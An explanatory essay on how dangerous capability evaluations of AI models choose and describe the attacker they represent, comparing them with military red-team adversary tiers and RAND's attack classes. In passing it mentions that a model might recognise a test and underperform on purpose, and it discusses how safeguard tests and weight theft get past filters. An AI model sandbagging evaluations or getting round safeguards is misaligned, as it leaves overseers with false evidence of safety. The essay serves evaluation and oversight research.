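# Adversary Tiers and Scoping Rules for Dangerous Capability Evaluations of AI

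## What do dangerous capability evaluations test, and where do they fall short?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests what an AI model could do, or help a person do, to cause severe harm. The usual subjects are biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. AI developers run most of these tests themselves before they release a model, sometimes with outside specialists or government institutes. They use the results to decide who may use the model and what safeguards to add.

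A dangerous capability evaluation depends as much on the threat actor, meaning the person, group or state whose misuse it represents, as on the model. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in August 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, counts a skill as dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. Musheno compares this path to a ladder. A state weapons programme already has many of the rungs, such as staff, money and materials, while a novice has almost none. A model's explanation of uranium enrichment may therefore help the state a good deal but hardly help the novice, who would still have no centrifuges.

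### The three methods

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) divides current dangerous capability evaluations into automated tests, expert red teaming and human uplift trials.

Automated tests are sets of questions or tasks that evaluators can run without much human oversight. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about laboratory troubleshooting, written by PhD-level virologists. Longer tests give the model tools and a task with many steps. These tests are easy to repeat and to compare across models, but once a model scores far above human experts, a higher score adds little information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released that February, reports a score of 48% on the hardest form of the virology test, against an average of 22% for human experts. Zhang objects that real misuse is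 interactive, with a person trying things and returning to the model, which a question set does not capture.

In expert red teaming, specialists play the attacker, work with the model on a harmful plan, and judge how much it helped. The result depends heavily on which specialists the developer finds. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a score of zero. A second problem is that many red-team exercises stop as soon as the model produces harmful text, so nobody learns whether a user could have acted on it, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes. Reports also rarely include a baseline, so readers often can't tell whether the same person could have found a frightening answer with a search engine.

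Uplift trials supply that baseline. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it, and to measure it researchers give one group the model and leave a control group with ordinary tools such as web search. Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it),

so that U = 1 means no help and U = 5 means a fivefold gain. If people without the model score zero and people with it succeed, the ratio is infinite, and they treat that as a warning flag: someone who could not do the thing at all now can. They also want a third group of runs in which the model works alone. Otherwise a high score might only mean that the human copied out the model's answer.

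The trials are slow and expensive, which keeps them small. In a June 2026 trial on novel chemical agents, Anthropic compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with a control group of just three who had only the internet. Researchers also can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless substitute tasks and have to argue separately that these resemble the real ones.

### From a score to a decision

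By Zhang's count, twelve developers had published frontier safety policies by April 2026. Each policy is a set of if-then commitments. If a model's tested ability crosses a threshold, the developer applies safeguards it chose in advance or holds the model back.

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model. It therefore runs filters that block dangerous requests as they arrive, controls who may get exemptions from those filters, and guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)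 against theft.

No single score decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. Failing a rule-out test is evidence that the model lacks the ability of concern, while passing it shows only that the test is no longer useful. Rule-in tests have a higher bar and are meant to provide positive evidence of danger. On one long virology task, a score below 50% rules the lower threshold out, a score above 80% counts towards ruling it in, and anything between calls for more testing. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests. Even a rule-in result did not settle the matter for Opus 4.6, because the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final decision after weighing all the evidence together.

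### One name for three exercises

In computer security and defence, a red team is a group with permission to act as an adversary to find weaknesses. A defence red team attacks its own side's networks, bases or weapon systems with the methods an enemy would use, within limits the owners have agreed, and reports how it got in. Armies also use the name for staff officers who criticise a commander's plan by arguing the enemy's case or challenging the plan's assumptions, but the comparison with AI testing concerns the teams that attack systems.

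AI developers apply the phrase to three jobs that need keeping apart.

- In a capability test, specialists use the model to pursue something harmful, to see how far it takes them.
- In a safeguard test, people try to get past the model's refusals, filters and monitoring.
- In a weight-security test, intruders try to steal the model from the company's computers, which is ordinary break-in work with an unusual prize.

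A good result in one of these is weak evidence about the others. If a model gives a would-be poisoner nothing useful, it may lack the chemistry knowledge, or a filter may have blocked what it could otherwise provide. To find out which, evaluators need a version of the model without the filter, and preferably one that was never trained to refuse. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic now sells a single model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and vetted organisations can apply for it. This makes it easier to separate ability from safeguards, since testers can look for ability in Mythos and for leaks in Fable. The separation is still imperfect. For its expert red teaming of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version without safety training, and even that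 version sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic judged that this did not change its conclusions.

Safeguards fail if a model's weights are stolen, because the thief can run the model without the company's filters. In June 2026 Anthropic conceded that a highly sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected biological abilities of Mythos 5, for example by stealing the weights. Even a perfect result on a safeguard test is no evidence of safety against that attacker, so the capability test is the relevant one.

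Capability evaluation differs from defence red teaming mainly in the role of the thing being tested. A defence red team attacks the thing under test, such as a network, and the owner can fix the weaknesses it finds. Safeguard tests and weight-security tests work the same way, so defence habits carry over to them fairly directly. In a capability evaluation, the thing under test is the attacker's tool, and the eventual target, such as a city or a power grid, is absent. Evaluators have to supply the rest of the attacker (the skill, time, money and persistence) and then estimate how much closer the tool brought that attacker to causing the harm. If they supply a weak attacker, they get a reassuring result because they barely used the tool.

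### Why a negative result means so little

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Mila institute in Montreal, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang).

A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure may be the fault of either the model or the attempt. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore argues that evaluations establish a lower bound on ability and never an upper one. Its best example comes from computer security. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of memory error. Researchers on another project then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the software around a model that supplies tools and organises its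 work. It exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly, so the first result had greatly understated its ability.

The effect has also appeared in a much newer model than GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic (2026) found that an experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's score on one test of AI research skill, compared with the company's standard set-up.

How much a negative result should lower concern depends on the strength of the attempt to find the ability. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and their test never raises a false alarm. If the test had a 30% chance of revealing the ability when it is there, a negative result should lower their estimate to about 41%. If it had a 95% chance, the same result should lower the estimate to just under 5%. Statisticians call this chance of detection the test's power, and Vaccaro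 and colleagues ask for at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would worry anyone. They also object to treating "no significant difference" as a finding of safety. Evaluators who want to claim that uplift is small should have to show that it falls within limits they set beforehand.

Krueger expects no amount of investment to solve the problem in the foreseeable future. That seems too pessimistic for misuse by people, for a reason Barnett and Thiergart give. Human attackers can use only the abilities they manage to draw out of a model, so if evaluators are better at this and still find nothing, that is evidence that the attackers would fail too. Evaluators may also have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without refusals or the chance to train it further on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but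 doubt they can outdo states, which have far more resources and whose true abilities are secret. They note that evaluators lose their head start if the model is stolen. They also warn that a model might recognise a test and underperform on purpose, a problem that extra effort may not fix.

So a negative result rules out danger only from attackers who try no harder than the testers did. Readers can use such a result only if the testers say how hard they tried and which attacker they had in mind.

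### The three weaknesses

Critics of dangerous capability evaluations make three complaints, and they are easy to run together.

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training. It is underpowered when testers put less work into it than the threat actor would. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 results, estimated that human participants in an RNA design task had two to ten times the model's resources. The model was allowed a million tokens (the units of text that models process), which cost about $50.

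An evaluation's scope is vague when the developer has not fixed in advance which attacker the test represents, under what conditions it applies, what it leaves out, or what result would change the decision. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but still had to ask what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

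Capture occurs when a tester's choices or findings shift to favour the organisation being tested. After Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the benchmark limits for automating AI research, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of sixteen of its own employees. The AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described this as the company "marking their own homework", in a comment included in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

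The evidence for capture is less direct than the evidence for the other problems. A scaffold that doubles a score demonstrates weak elicitation, and anyone can read a policy and see that it names no attacker. The employee survey demonstrates only an opportunity for bias. No one has shown that the sixteen employees shaded their answers, and the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the public evidence. But they found it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party check of that conclusion, although it had sought one for other risks. Without such a check, outsiders cannot tell whether the judgement was honest or just convenient.

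### The statement on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had largely exhausted its automated tests for CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), the next threshold above the model. A model would cross that threshold by giving substantial uplift to a state weapons programme of moderate means. Anthropic therefore relied on uplift trials and expert red teams. In one trial, on creative biology, people with the model scored about twice as well as the control group, but the experts did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

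Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but warned that clearly ruling out the next one "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". Zhang reports this as an admission that Anthropic could not confidently rule the danger out. That is fair about Anthropic's confidence, but it omits that the company did rule the danger out, though less clearly than it would have liked. Anthropic was warning that it was running out of ways to show that a model is not dangerous, not that Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

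Anthropic explained that, partly because of restrictions on access to information, "we have a limited understanding of the threat actors", of the abilities that matter to them, and of how those abilities turn into risk in the world. A harder benchmark would not fix this, because the company lacked a description of the attacker, and much of what governments know about such attackers is secret.

Coverage was also uneven. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own for Opus 4.6 because it prioritized biology. It left nuclear and radiological questions to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level measures and guidance with the company, and Anthropic does not publish the results. Under time pressure, staff also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate it. Anthropic disclosed this as a structural risk but judged it not significant for this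 model.

Anthropic has continued to reach this verdict on later models, but with more difficulty. In June 2026 it placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The threshold had also changed. CBRN-4 concerned help to a state programme, whereas CB-2 concerns the replacement of scarce experts, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revision of the novel-weapons threshold. Rule-outs from February and November therefore apply different thresholds, and comparing them does not show how much margin remains. Mowshowitz thought the November verdict was correct but was not convinced that the method would identify in advance when a model would cross the threshold.

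## How do defence red teams grade attackers, and can they play the strongest ones?

A defence red team starts from a description of the enemy it will play. Anthropic lacked one when it judged Opus 4.6. An adversary tier condenses this description into a single grade for an attacker's skill, money, time, people and equipment. Two of the scales in use grew out of US military work, and a third came from researchers trying to prevent the theft of AI models. All three grade attacks on computers, so they don't cover a person trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, who may have plenty of money but lack a laboratory or the skill to use one.

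### The Defense Science Board's six tiers

The oldest scale is in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by the Defense Science Board, which gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. The Board's 24-member task force spent 18 months studying whether American military systems would keep working under attack from a sophisticated enemy, and concluded that nobody could be confident they would.

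The task force graded attackers mainly by how they get vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an intruder in. Attackers in Tiers I and II use flaws that are already public, those in Tiers III and IV can find new ones, and those in Tiers V and VI can create them, even in otherwise well-protected systems.

| Tier | Who | What separates it from the tier below |
|---|---|---|
| I | Amateurs, or "script kiddies" | The bottom of the scale: they rely on other people's code and other people's plans |
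| II | More experienced hackers | They write their own tools for publicly known flaws and want something specific, such as financial data |
| III | Skilled criminals | They discover unknown flaws, hide deep in the operating system and steal data to sell |
| IV | Criminal or state teams | They do this work as organised, well-funded professionals |
| V | States | They plant flaws in products during design, manufacture or delivery |
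| VI | States | They add spies, bribery and physical access, and run many such operations at once |

Higher tiers cost far more to reach. At the time, anyone could buy a ready-made attack kit for between $40 and $4,000 and use it on any known flaw that the victim had not fixed. The Board put Flame, a complex, recently discovered piece of malware, in Tier IV because it had probably needed a well-funded professional team. Reaching Tiers V and VI took billions of dollars and years of work, and the Board thought that only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, had done so.

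The Board's example of a created vulnerability is a set of bugged typewriters from the Cold War. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen IBM Selectrics reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad, each with a Soviet part inside. The part looked like the original support bar but sent nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. It transmitted in bursts to defeat American detection equipment, and its circuits used designs that engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA) had never seen. The Americans found it only because a friendly intelligence service that had faced a similar attack tipped them off. A team of clever hackers testing the embassy's security would probably have missed it.

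Tier IV differs from Tier III mostly in scale, as Tier VI does from Tier V. The Board accepted that a state with enough time could get into almost any single target. Tier VI attackers differ in having the money, people and equipment to do this to many targets at once. This scale is hard for red teams to imitate, because a small team can't reproduce a large organisation even if it manages to copy a technique.

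The Board also warned against reading the scale too literally. Strong attackers use the weakest method that will do the job, partly to hide among ordinary attacks, so a crude attack is poor evidence that the attacker is weak. A state may lend its abilities to a criminal group that works for it. Low-tier attackers can also use very sophisticated tools once someone else has built and exposed them.

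The warning about tools matters for AI because a model that could find new vulnerabilities would give a Tier I attacker something close to a Tier III ability without the years of practice. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the tier therefore has to describe what the attacker can do without the model. Otherwise the evaluators would be grading the person and the tool together, and could not tell how much the tool had added.

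### The Pentagon's four levels

The Pentagon uses a coarser scale of four levels, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO) described in its 2018 report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*.

- A nascent threat has little or no organised cyber ability and knows nothing about the target network beyond what is public.
- A limited threat can pick out easily accessible, unencrypted networks that run common operating systems, and attack them with publicly available tools. It does some planning.
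- A moderate threat uses customised malicious software, collects intelligence widely, and can get into more isolated networks. It sometimes causes limited damage to critical infrastructure.
- An advanced threat may run long, complex operations that combine several sources of intelligence to reach high-value networks. It may also study one target in technical detail so that it can do more harm.

The first step up the scale is the ability to choose a target and plan an attack on it. The second is the ability to make one's own tools, and the third is mostly patience and knowledge of a particular victim. The definitions contain no numbers, such as a headcount, budget or length of time, that testers could use to settle a disagreement about whether a team had played a moderate or an advanced threat. The top level also has no upper limit, so "advanced" covers both a competent spy agency's routine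 work and a superpower's most important operation of the year.

### RAND's five classes

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) separated those two cases in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organisation RAND on protecting AI companies' models from theft. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of leading AI companies and six government security specialists, and sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5.

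OC1 covers amateur attempts by hobbyists and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers. OC2 covers opportunistic attacks by professionals, such as a moderate effort by an individual hacker or a capable group's attack on a low-priority target. OC3 covers crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers standard operations by leading cyber institutions, and OC5 covers top-priority operations by the very best of them.

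The definition of OC5 allows for about 1,000 people whose skills in hacking, human intelligence and physical break-ins are years ahead of anything publicly known. They may spend years and up to $1 billion on a single operation, and they start with infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades.

These classes grade operations, whereas the other two scales grade attackers. The same state can therefore mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, depending on how much it wants what each has. Because "a state programme" could mean either class, evaluators who use the phrase still have to say how high a priority the programme gives to the task.

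RAND listed 38 ways of stealing a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins, and experts scored how feasible each was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. Eight got the lowest score for OC1 to OC3 but a higher one for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals can reasonably choose not to defend against them. Attacks do not always take much skill or money, though. One USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer costs $180.

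RAND's scale is the most precise of the three, but it has some weaknesses, most of which RAND acknowledges. It combines funding, expertise, staff, prior access and infrastructure into a single ranking, and assumes that each class has everything the classes below it have. Real attackers' resources are more uneven. A disgruntled employee may have excellent access and no money, while a terrorist organisation may be rich and have no access, yet both are OC3. An actor profile, which grades each resource separately, would distinguish them.

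An operation's budget can also understate what the attacker is able to do, because the attacker may already have methods that cost very little to reuse. A way of breaking into the Chrome browser might cost an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that has already developed one can use it again in an operation with a much smaller budget.

The experts also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Many national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so anyone who relies on known cases will underestimate the strongest attackers. RAND has still kept the same five levels in later work. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies them to the theft of research ideas, which can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

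### Which tier should a test use?

The Defense Science Board used its tiers to decide where to spend money on defence. It thought good ordinary security could hold off Tiers I and II. Against Tiers III and IV, the Pentagon would also need ways to limit the damage after a break-in. The Board considered it impossible to defend fully against Tiers V and VI, so the country would have to rely partly on deterrence.

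The Board called protecting every military system to the highest standard "unaffordable for the nation". It proposed protecting the nuclear forces and a small part of the conventional forces to that standard. For example, the Pentagon might set aside 20 aircraft from a fleet of hundreds and keep them entirely separate from the rest.

The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who approves and reports on tests of US military systems, has a much simpler rule. In the *Cybersecurity OTE Guidance* (2018), DOT&E tells test planners: "An advanced cyber threat is appropriate for all systems."

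The two rules are compatible because the Board was choosing what to defend against, while DOT&E was choosing what to test against. Testing a system against an attacker that nobody can afford to keep out can make sense, because a commander who knows the system would fail can plan to fight without it. The Board seems to have agreed, since it complained that most of the nuclear forces' systems had never had an end-to-end assessment against a Tier V or VI attack.

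The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that admits it may not be able to keep out a determined state, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

The practical objection to DOT&E's rule is that the Pentagon would need a great many people who can play an advanced attacker. DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* lists the programmes that completed operational cyber tests in the 2019 fiscal year, and they range from the F-35 fighter to an Army payroll system and a vehicle that lays bridges. DOT&E replies that the Pentagon does not buy its most expensive systems to counter moderate threats, so a test against a moderate threat leaves out the enemy that the system exists to fight. That is a good argument for the F-35, but it is less convincing for the payroll system, unless an attacker could use payroll to reach something more valuable. Such routes do exist, and GAO points out that business systems sometimes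 share networks with weapons.

### Who describes the enemy?

In a defence test, intelligence agencies assess what foreign attackers can do, the test planners cite those assessments, and the red team portrays the attacker they describe. Neither the red team nor the weapon's developers are supposed to invent the attacker. Under DOT&E's 2018 guidance, a test plan must describe the cyber threat the system will face in service and refer to the relevant threat documents.

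The agencies also help with the details of testing. In fiscal 2019, DOT&E worked with the Defense Intelligence Agency and several other bodies to make sure that testers and the rest of the Pentagon had the same picture of the threat. In a long red-team operation in fiscal 2023, the teams chose targets using real intelligence about cyberattacks. More recently, a group called TETRA arranged for an Army threat office to show DOT&E which stand-ins for enemy capabilities it had, so that DOT&E could choose better ones when designing tests.

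This division of labour keeps the choice of attacker away from the contractor, who would be tempted to choose a weak one to get a good result, and from the red team, which might choose whichever one it already knew how to play. An outside threat assessment also defines "advanced" more specifically than the four-level scale does.

This approach works less well for the strongest attackers. The Board judged in 2013 that US intelligence on the most capable foreign attackers was inadequate, so the description of them may lack detail. Secrecy also means that soldiers practise against a weaker enemy than the one their government knows about. DOT&E complained in its fiscal 2023 report, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, that the high classification of intelligence on advanced adversaries kept its own teams from imitating them fully.

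This is both a useful model and a warning for AI developers. A government could relax some of the secrecy that limits what Anthropic knows about threat actors. But the Pentagon's red teams still don't get everything they need, even though they work for the same department as several of the intelligence agencies.

### What modest teams achieved

GAO's auditors read the reports of cyber tests on weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Nearly every major programme that went through operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities that could have wrecked its mission, and the test teams found them using nascent to moderate methods.

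In one case, two testers needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, because an attacker with months to spend doesn't much care whether a password takes hours or days. One team made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Several systems used commercial software that still had the default password, so the testers looked it up online.

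The defenders often noticed nothing. One red team worked for several weeks without detection, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately noisy. When testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, its operators weren't suspicious, because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system's intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red, and the staff had learned to ignore it. Known flaws could also go unfixed for years. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the next team used the same vulnerabilities to take control.

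The Defense Science Board had seen similar results in exercises, where small red teams with a few days and tools from the internet disrupted military operations so badly that the organisers usually had to restart the exercise without the cyberattack.

Because the attackers were weak, these results are strong evidence that the systems are vulnerable. A system that two people can break into in a day would also fall to a foreign intelligence service, so an OC5 team isn't needed to show that. The results are much weaker evidence of how bad the problem is. Most of the tests took between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Testers also looked for the easiest way in and had little reason to look for a second. They generally did not test the industrial control systems inside weapons, and none of the tests that GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts. The Board's Tier V attackers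 work by tampering with parts on their way to the customer, so the tests left out both the attackers and the methods at the top of the scale.

Some of the officials responsible for the weapons made the opposite complaint, that the tests were unrealistically hard because the red teams received information and access that a real enemy would not have. Testers and NSA officials dismissed this, replying that a real enemy has far more time and money and that the extra access makes up for some of the difference. Testers call an agreed grant of this kind a white card. Their argument seems right when the team could plausibly have gained the access itself with more time. The access helps less with the rest of the attack, because a team given a password still has only its own tools and experience once it is inside.

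### Can a red team play a state?

DOT&E pays for red teams to attack military commands during exercises, and its annual reports discuss how convincingly the teams played the enemy. Its fiscal 2018 report, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, warned of a gap between the Pentagon's red teams and "the advanced persistent threat", the usual term for state attackers who stay in a network for a long time.

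A year later, DOT&E said the gap was widening. A few red teams imitated enemy software and methods well, but most could play a moderate threat at best, and none could routinely operate at the level of an advanced state. The office followed more than 60 operational tests across 36 programmes that year, and in most of them the simulated attack was much weaker than a real attack by an advanced enemy. Several teams had lost so much skill that DOT&E could no longer use them effectively, although the NSA had certified them.

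The red teams did not recover in the following years. In its report for fiscal 2022, DOT&E blamed "persistent resource and personnel shortfalls" for its limited ability to test against state-level teams. In its next report, DOT&E said the red teams had lost many of their experienced and expert members over several years, and it expected the damage to take many more years and much more money to repair. Private companies offered better pay and opportunities. The teams also had no reliable supply of new attack tools, which they needed because virus scanners are updated to recognise the old ones.

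DOT&E has tried to make up for the experts it can't hire by drawing on people from national laboratories, universities and industry. They form an "advanced cyber operations" team, which DOT&E sends to strengthen the ordinary red teams. This probably helps the red teams' technique, but demand for these experts was also growing.

Meanwhile, the defences improved. In the 2018 report, red teams were already finding it harder to get into some networks. By fiscal 2023, most of the commands that DOT&E assessed had effective outer defences, and defenders stopped more of the simulated attacks before the red team reached its goal. However, red teams that got inside generally succeeded.

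The weakness of red teams matters more as defences improve. While modest teams kept winning, their limits hardly mattered. Once they start to fail, it is unclear whether the defence is strong or the team is too weak, and a negative result in an AI evaluation is ambiguous in the same way. DOT&E worried that weak portrayals of attackers could leave commanders with "a false sense of confidence".

#### Longer operations

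An ordinary exercise or test lasts one to two weeks. To imitate a more patient enemy, DOT&E also pays for "persistent cyber operations", in which a red team stays on a network for much longer. The team has time to look around quietly, collect more powerful permissions, and move across the network before it does any damage. It can then hand over its access to the team that plays the enemy in the next exercise.

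DOT&E supported such operations at six commands in fiscal 2019 and seven in fiscal 2023. By fiscal 2021 they were a regular part of its 45 assessments, described in DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*. In one 2023 operation, three red teams worked across several regions for about six months before two large exercises. DOT&E reports that the longer operations have found critical vulnerabilities that earlier work had missed, which is consistent with the short tests having been limited by time as well as talent.

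Six months is still a modest effort by the standards of the strongest attackers. If 30 people had worked full-time on the 2023 operation, it would have taken 15 person-years. An OC5 operation with 1,000 people over two years would take 2,000 person-years, more than a hundred times as much. The comparison is crude, since red teams can receive access by agreement and don't have to build everything from scratch. But it suggests that a red team operation labelled "nation-state" can involve far less effort than the strongest attackers would put in.

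#### How good is the evidence?

The case that red teams fall short depends heavily on DOT&E's own judgement. The office publishes no score for its teams, and an outsider can't check what "moderate" meant in a particular year. DOT&E also has an interest in the answer, because it asks for more money for red teams in the same reports.

However, the office fairly readily reports good news about defences and individual teams, which it might have left out if it only wanted money. GAO, which doesn't run red teams, came to a similar view from the test records. The complaint has also lasted through several changes of leadership and budget. It probably isn't just a bargaining position, though the size of the gap is unknown.

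Recent reports support the same conclusion in more general terms. According to Bertuca's summary of the fiscal 2024 report in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (2025), the testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against new technologies, including AI and cyberattack. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), its acting head, Carroll Quade, called for "significant and sustained investments" in test facilities, partly so that testers could imitate enemy systems that use AI. He also promised to overhaul the Pentagon's test policy and manuals.

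### A specification for the top tier

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) proposes setting out what a test against the strongest attackers should involve. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible projects for the field, and "Create specifications for top-tier AI security red-teaming" came second for cost-effectiveness, behind a shared library of security tools and advice. The specifications would set standards and methods for red teams that match their attacks to a particular adversary, and would cover both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them.

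The project did not make the separate list of the ten most important projects, which ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first. So the participants seem to have considered this project cheap more than urgent.

A call to create such specifications implies that the existing ones are inadequate, and the gap is visible in the three scales. RAND says that an OC5 operation may involve 1,000 people, but not how long a red team of ten must work, which methods it must try, or how much access it should receive before it can reasonably claim to have represented such an operation. Without agreed requirements, any firm can sell a "nation-state" test, and the buyer has no good way to compare it with another firm's.

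Commercial red teams are unlikely to reach OC5 by themselves. They can pay the salaries that have been drawing experts away from the Pentagon's red teams, but much of what makes an OC5 attacker strong can't be bought. A security company doesn't have decades of secret access to foreign networks. It can't lawfully blackmail a client's engineers or plant agents among a supplier's staff, and few clients would agree to a test that lasted for years. A realistic specification would require the team to state which parts of the attacker it played, which parts it received by agreement, and which it left out.

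Gekker and colleagues also recommend that governments share classified threat intelligence with AI companies. That would bring the companies closer to the Pentagon's arrangement, in which someone with access to classified information describes the adversary. Secrecy hampers the Pentagon's own teams, and it would presumably hamper private companies more.

Three of the red-teaming proposal's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and model evaluation to AI developers and governments. The paper's disclosure statement acknowledges that the specifications could expand the market for Irregular's services. One of the three, Dan Lahav, also helped to write RAND's OC scale. RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the choice of method or the recommendations favoured the authors with a financial interest.

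That interest is a better reason to care who writes the specification than to doubt the need for one. DOT&E has a budget to defend but doesn't sell red-teaming, and it has reported since at least 2018 that its own teams can't fully play the enemies they are supposed to represent.

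## Which attackers do AI developers say they test for?

AI developers write their own descriptions of attackers, usually in a few words of a frontier safety policy, whereas intelligence agencies describe the enemy that a Pentagon red team will play. For a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang read the twelve policies as they stood on 21 April 2026 and copied out the phrases about who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

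### Twelve policies and one specific attacker

Most of the phrases are labels, such as Amazon's "non-subject matter expert", Meta's "high-skilled actors" and Microsoft's "low-skilled actor". A few developers add a level of education. For example, Microsoft's expert has a PhD in a related field, and Amazon's moderately skilled hacker understands offensive cyber operations about as well as an undergraduate. Part of the description from G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, covers methods such as fine-tuning rather than people. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker.

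In July 2024, Magic, a start-up that builds AI coding tools, described a much more specific attacker, a "talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor". This attacker spends three months and $1 million on computing power and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

Testers could follow Magic's description by recruiting a good computer science student, setting a deadline and capping spending. Two teams working separately would build roughly the same test, whereas if they had to represent a "well-resourced" actor, they might choose budgets that differ by a factor of a hundred. Magic still left some things open, such as what counts as a substantial chance and whether the student has any help. The description also doesn't show that Magic ran the test.

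Several developers that label attackers vaguely still promise realistic tests. Microsoft wants evaluators to extrapolate their effort to real actors' resources, and Meta wants to model "competent, incentivized adversaries". Zhang objects that nobody can check a promise of realism without knowing who the attacker is. For example, giving a model either five or a hundred attempts at a task could be realistic, depending on how much time and money the attacker has.

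The survey covers only published policies, so a developer may have a better description of attackers that it hasn't published. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, refers to structured processes for developing risk scenarios and threat models. But an unpublished description doesn't commit a developer before it sees the results, as a published policy does.

The policies are vague about more than attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on unmeasurable words like "severe". California law may encourage this vagueness, because the state can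 fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, and a violation is easier to prove when the policy is precise.

### What the largest developers say now

Anthropic has changed its description of the strongest biological and chemical attacker several times. In March 2025 it added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes. By April 2026 the policy referred to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and in May Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold again "to better track the threat model of concern". The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading international universities. This example is much closer to Magic's level of detail than anything Zhang found in the April policy.

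Anthropic has used a different standard for its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding at least as many serious ways past its filters as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that an automated red-teaming system met the goal in October. This standard is clearer than "sophisticated actors" because Anthropic can count the bounty hunters' results. Anthropic hoped the work would eventually help it stay ahead of large state-sponsored teams, but bounty hunters are a poor stand-in for a state, so meeting the goal doesn't show that it is ahead of them.

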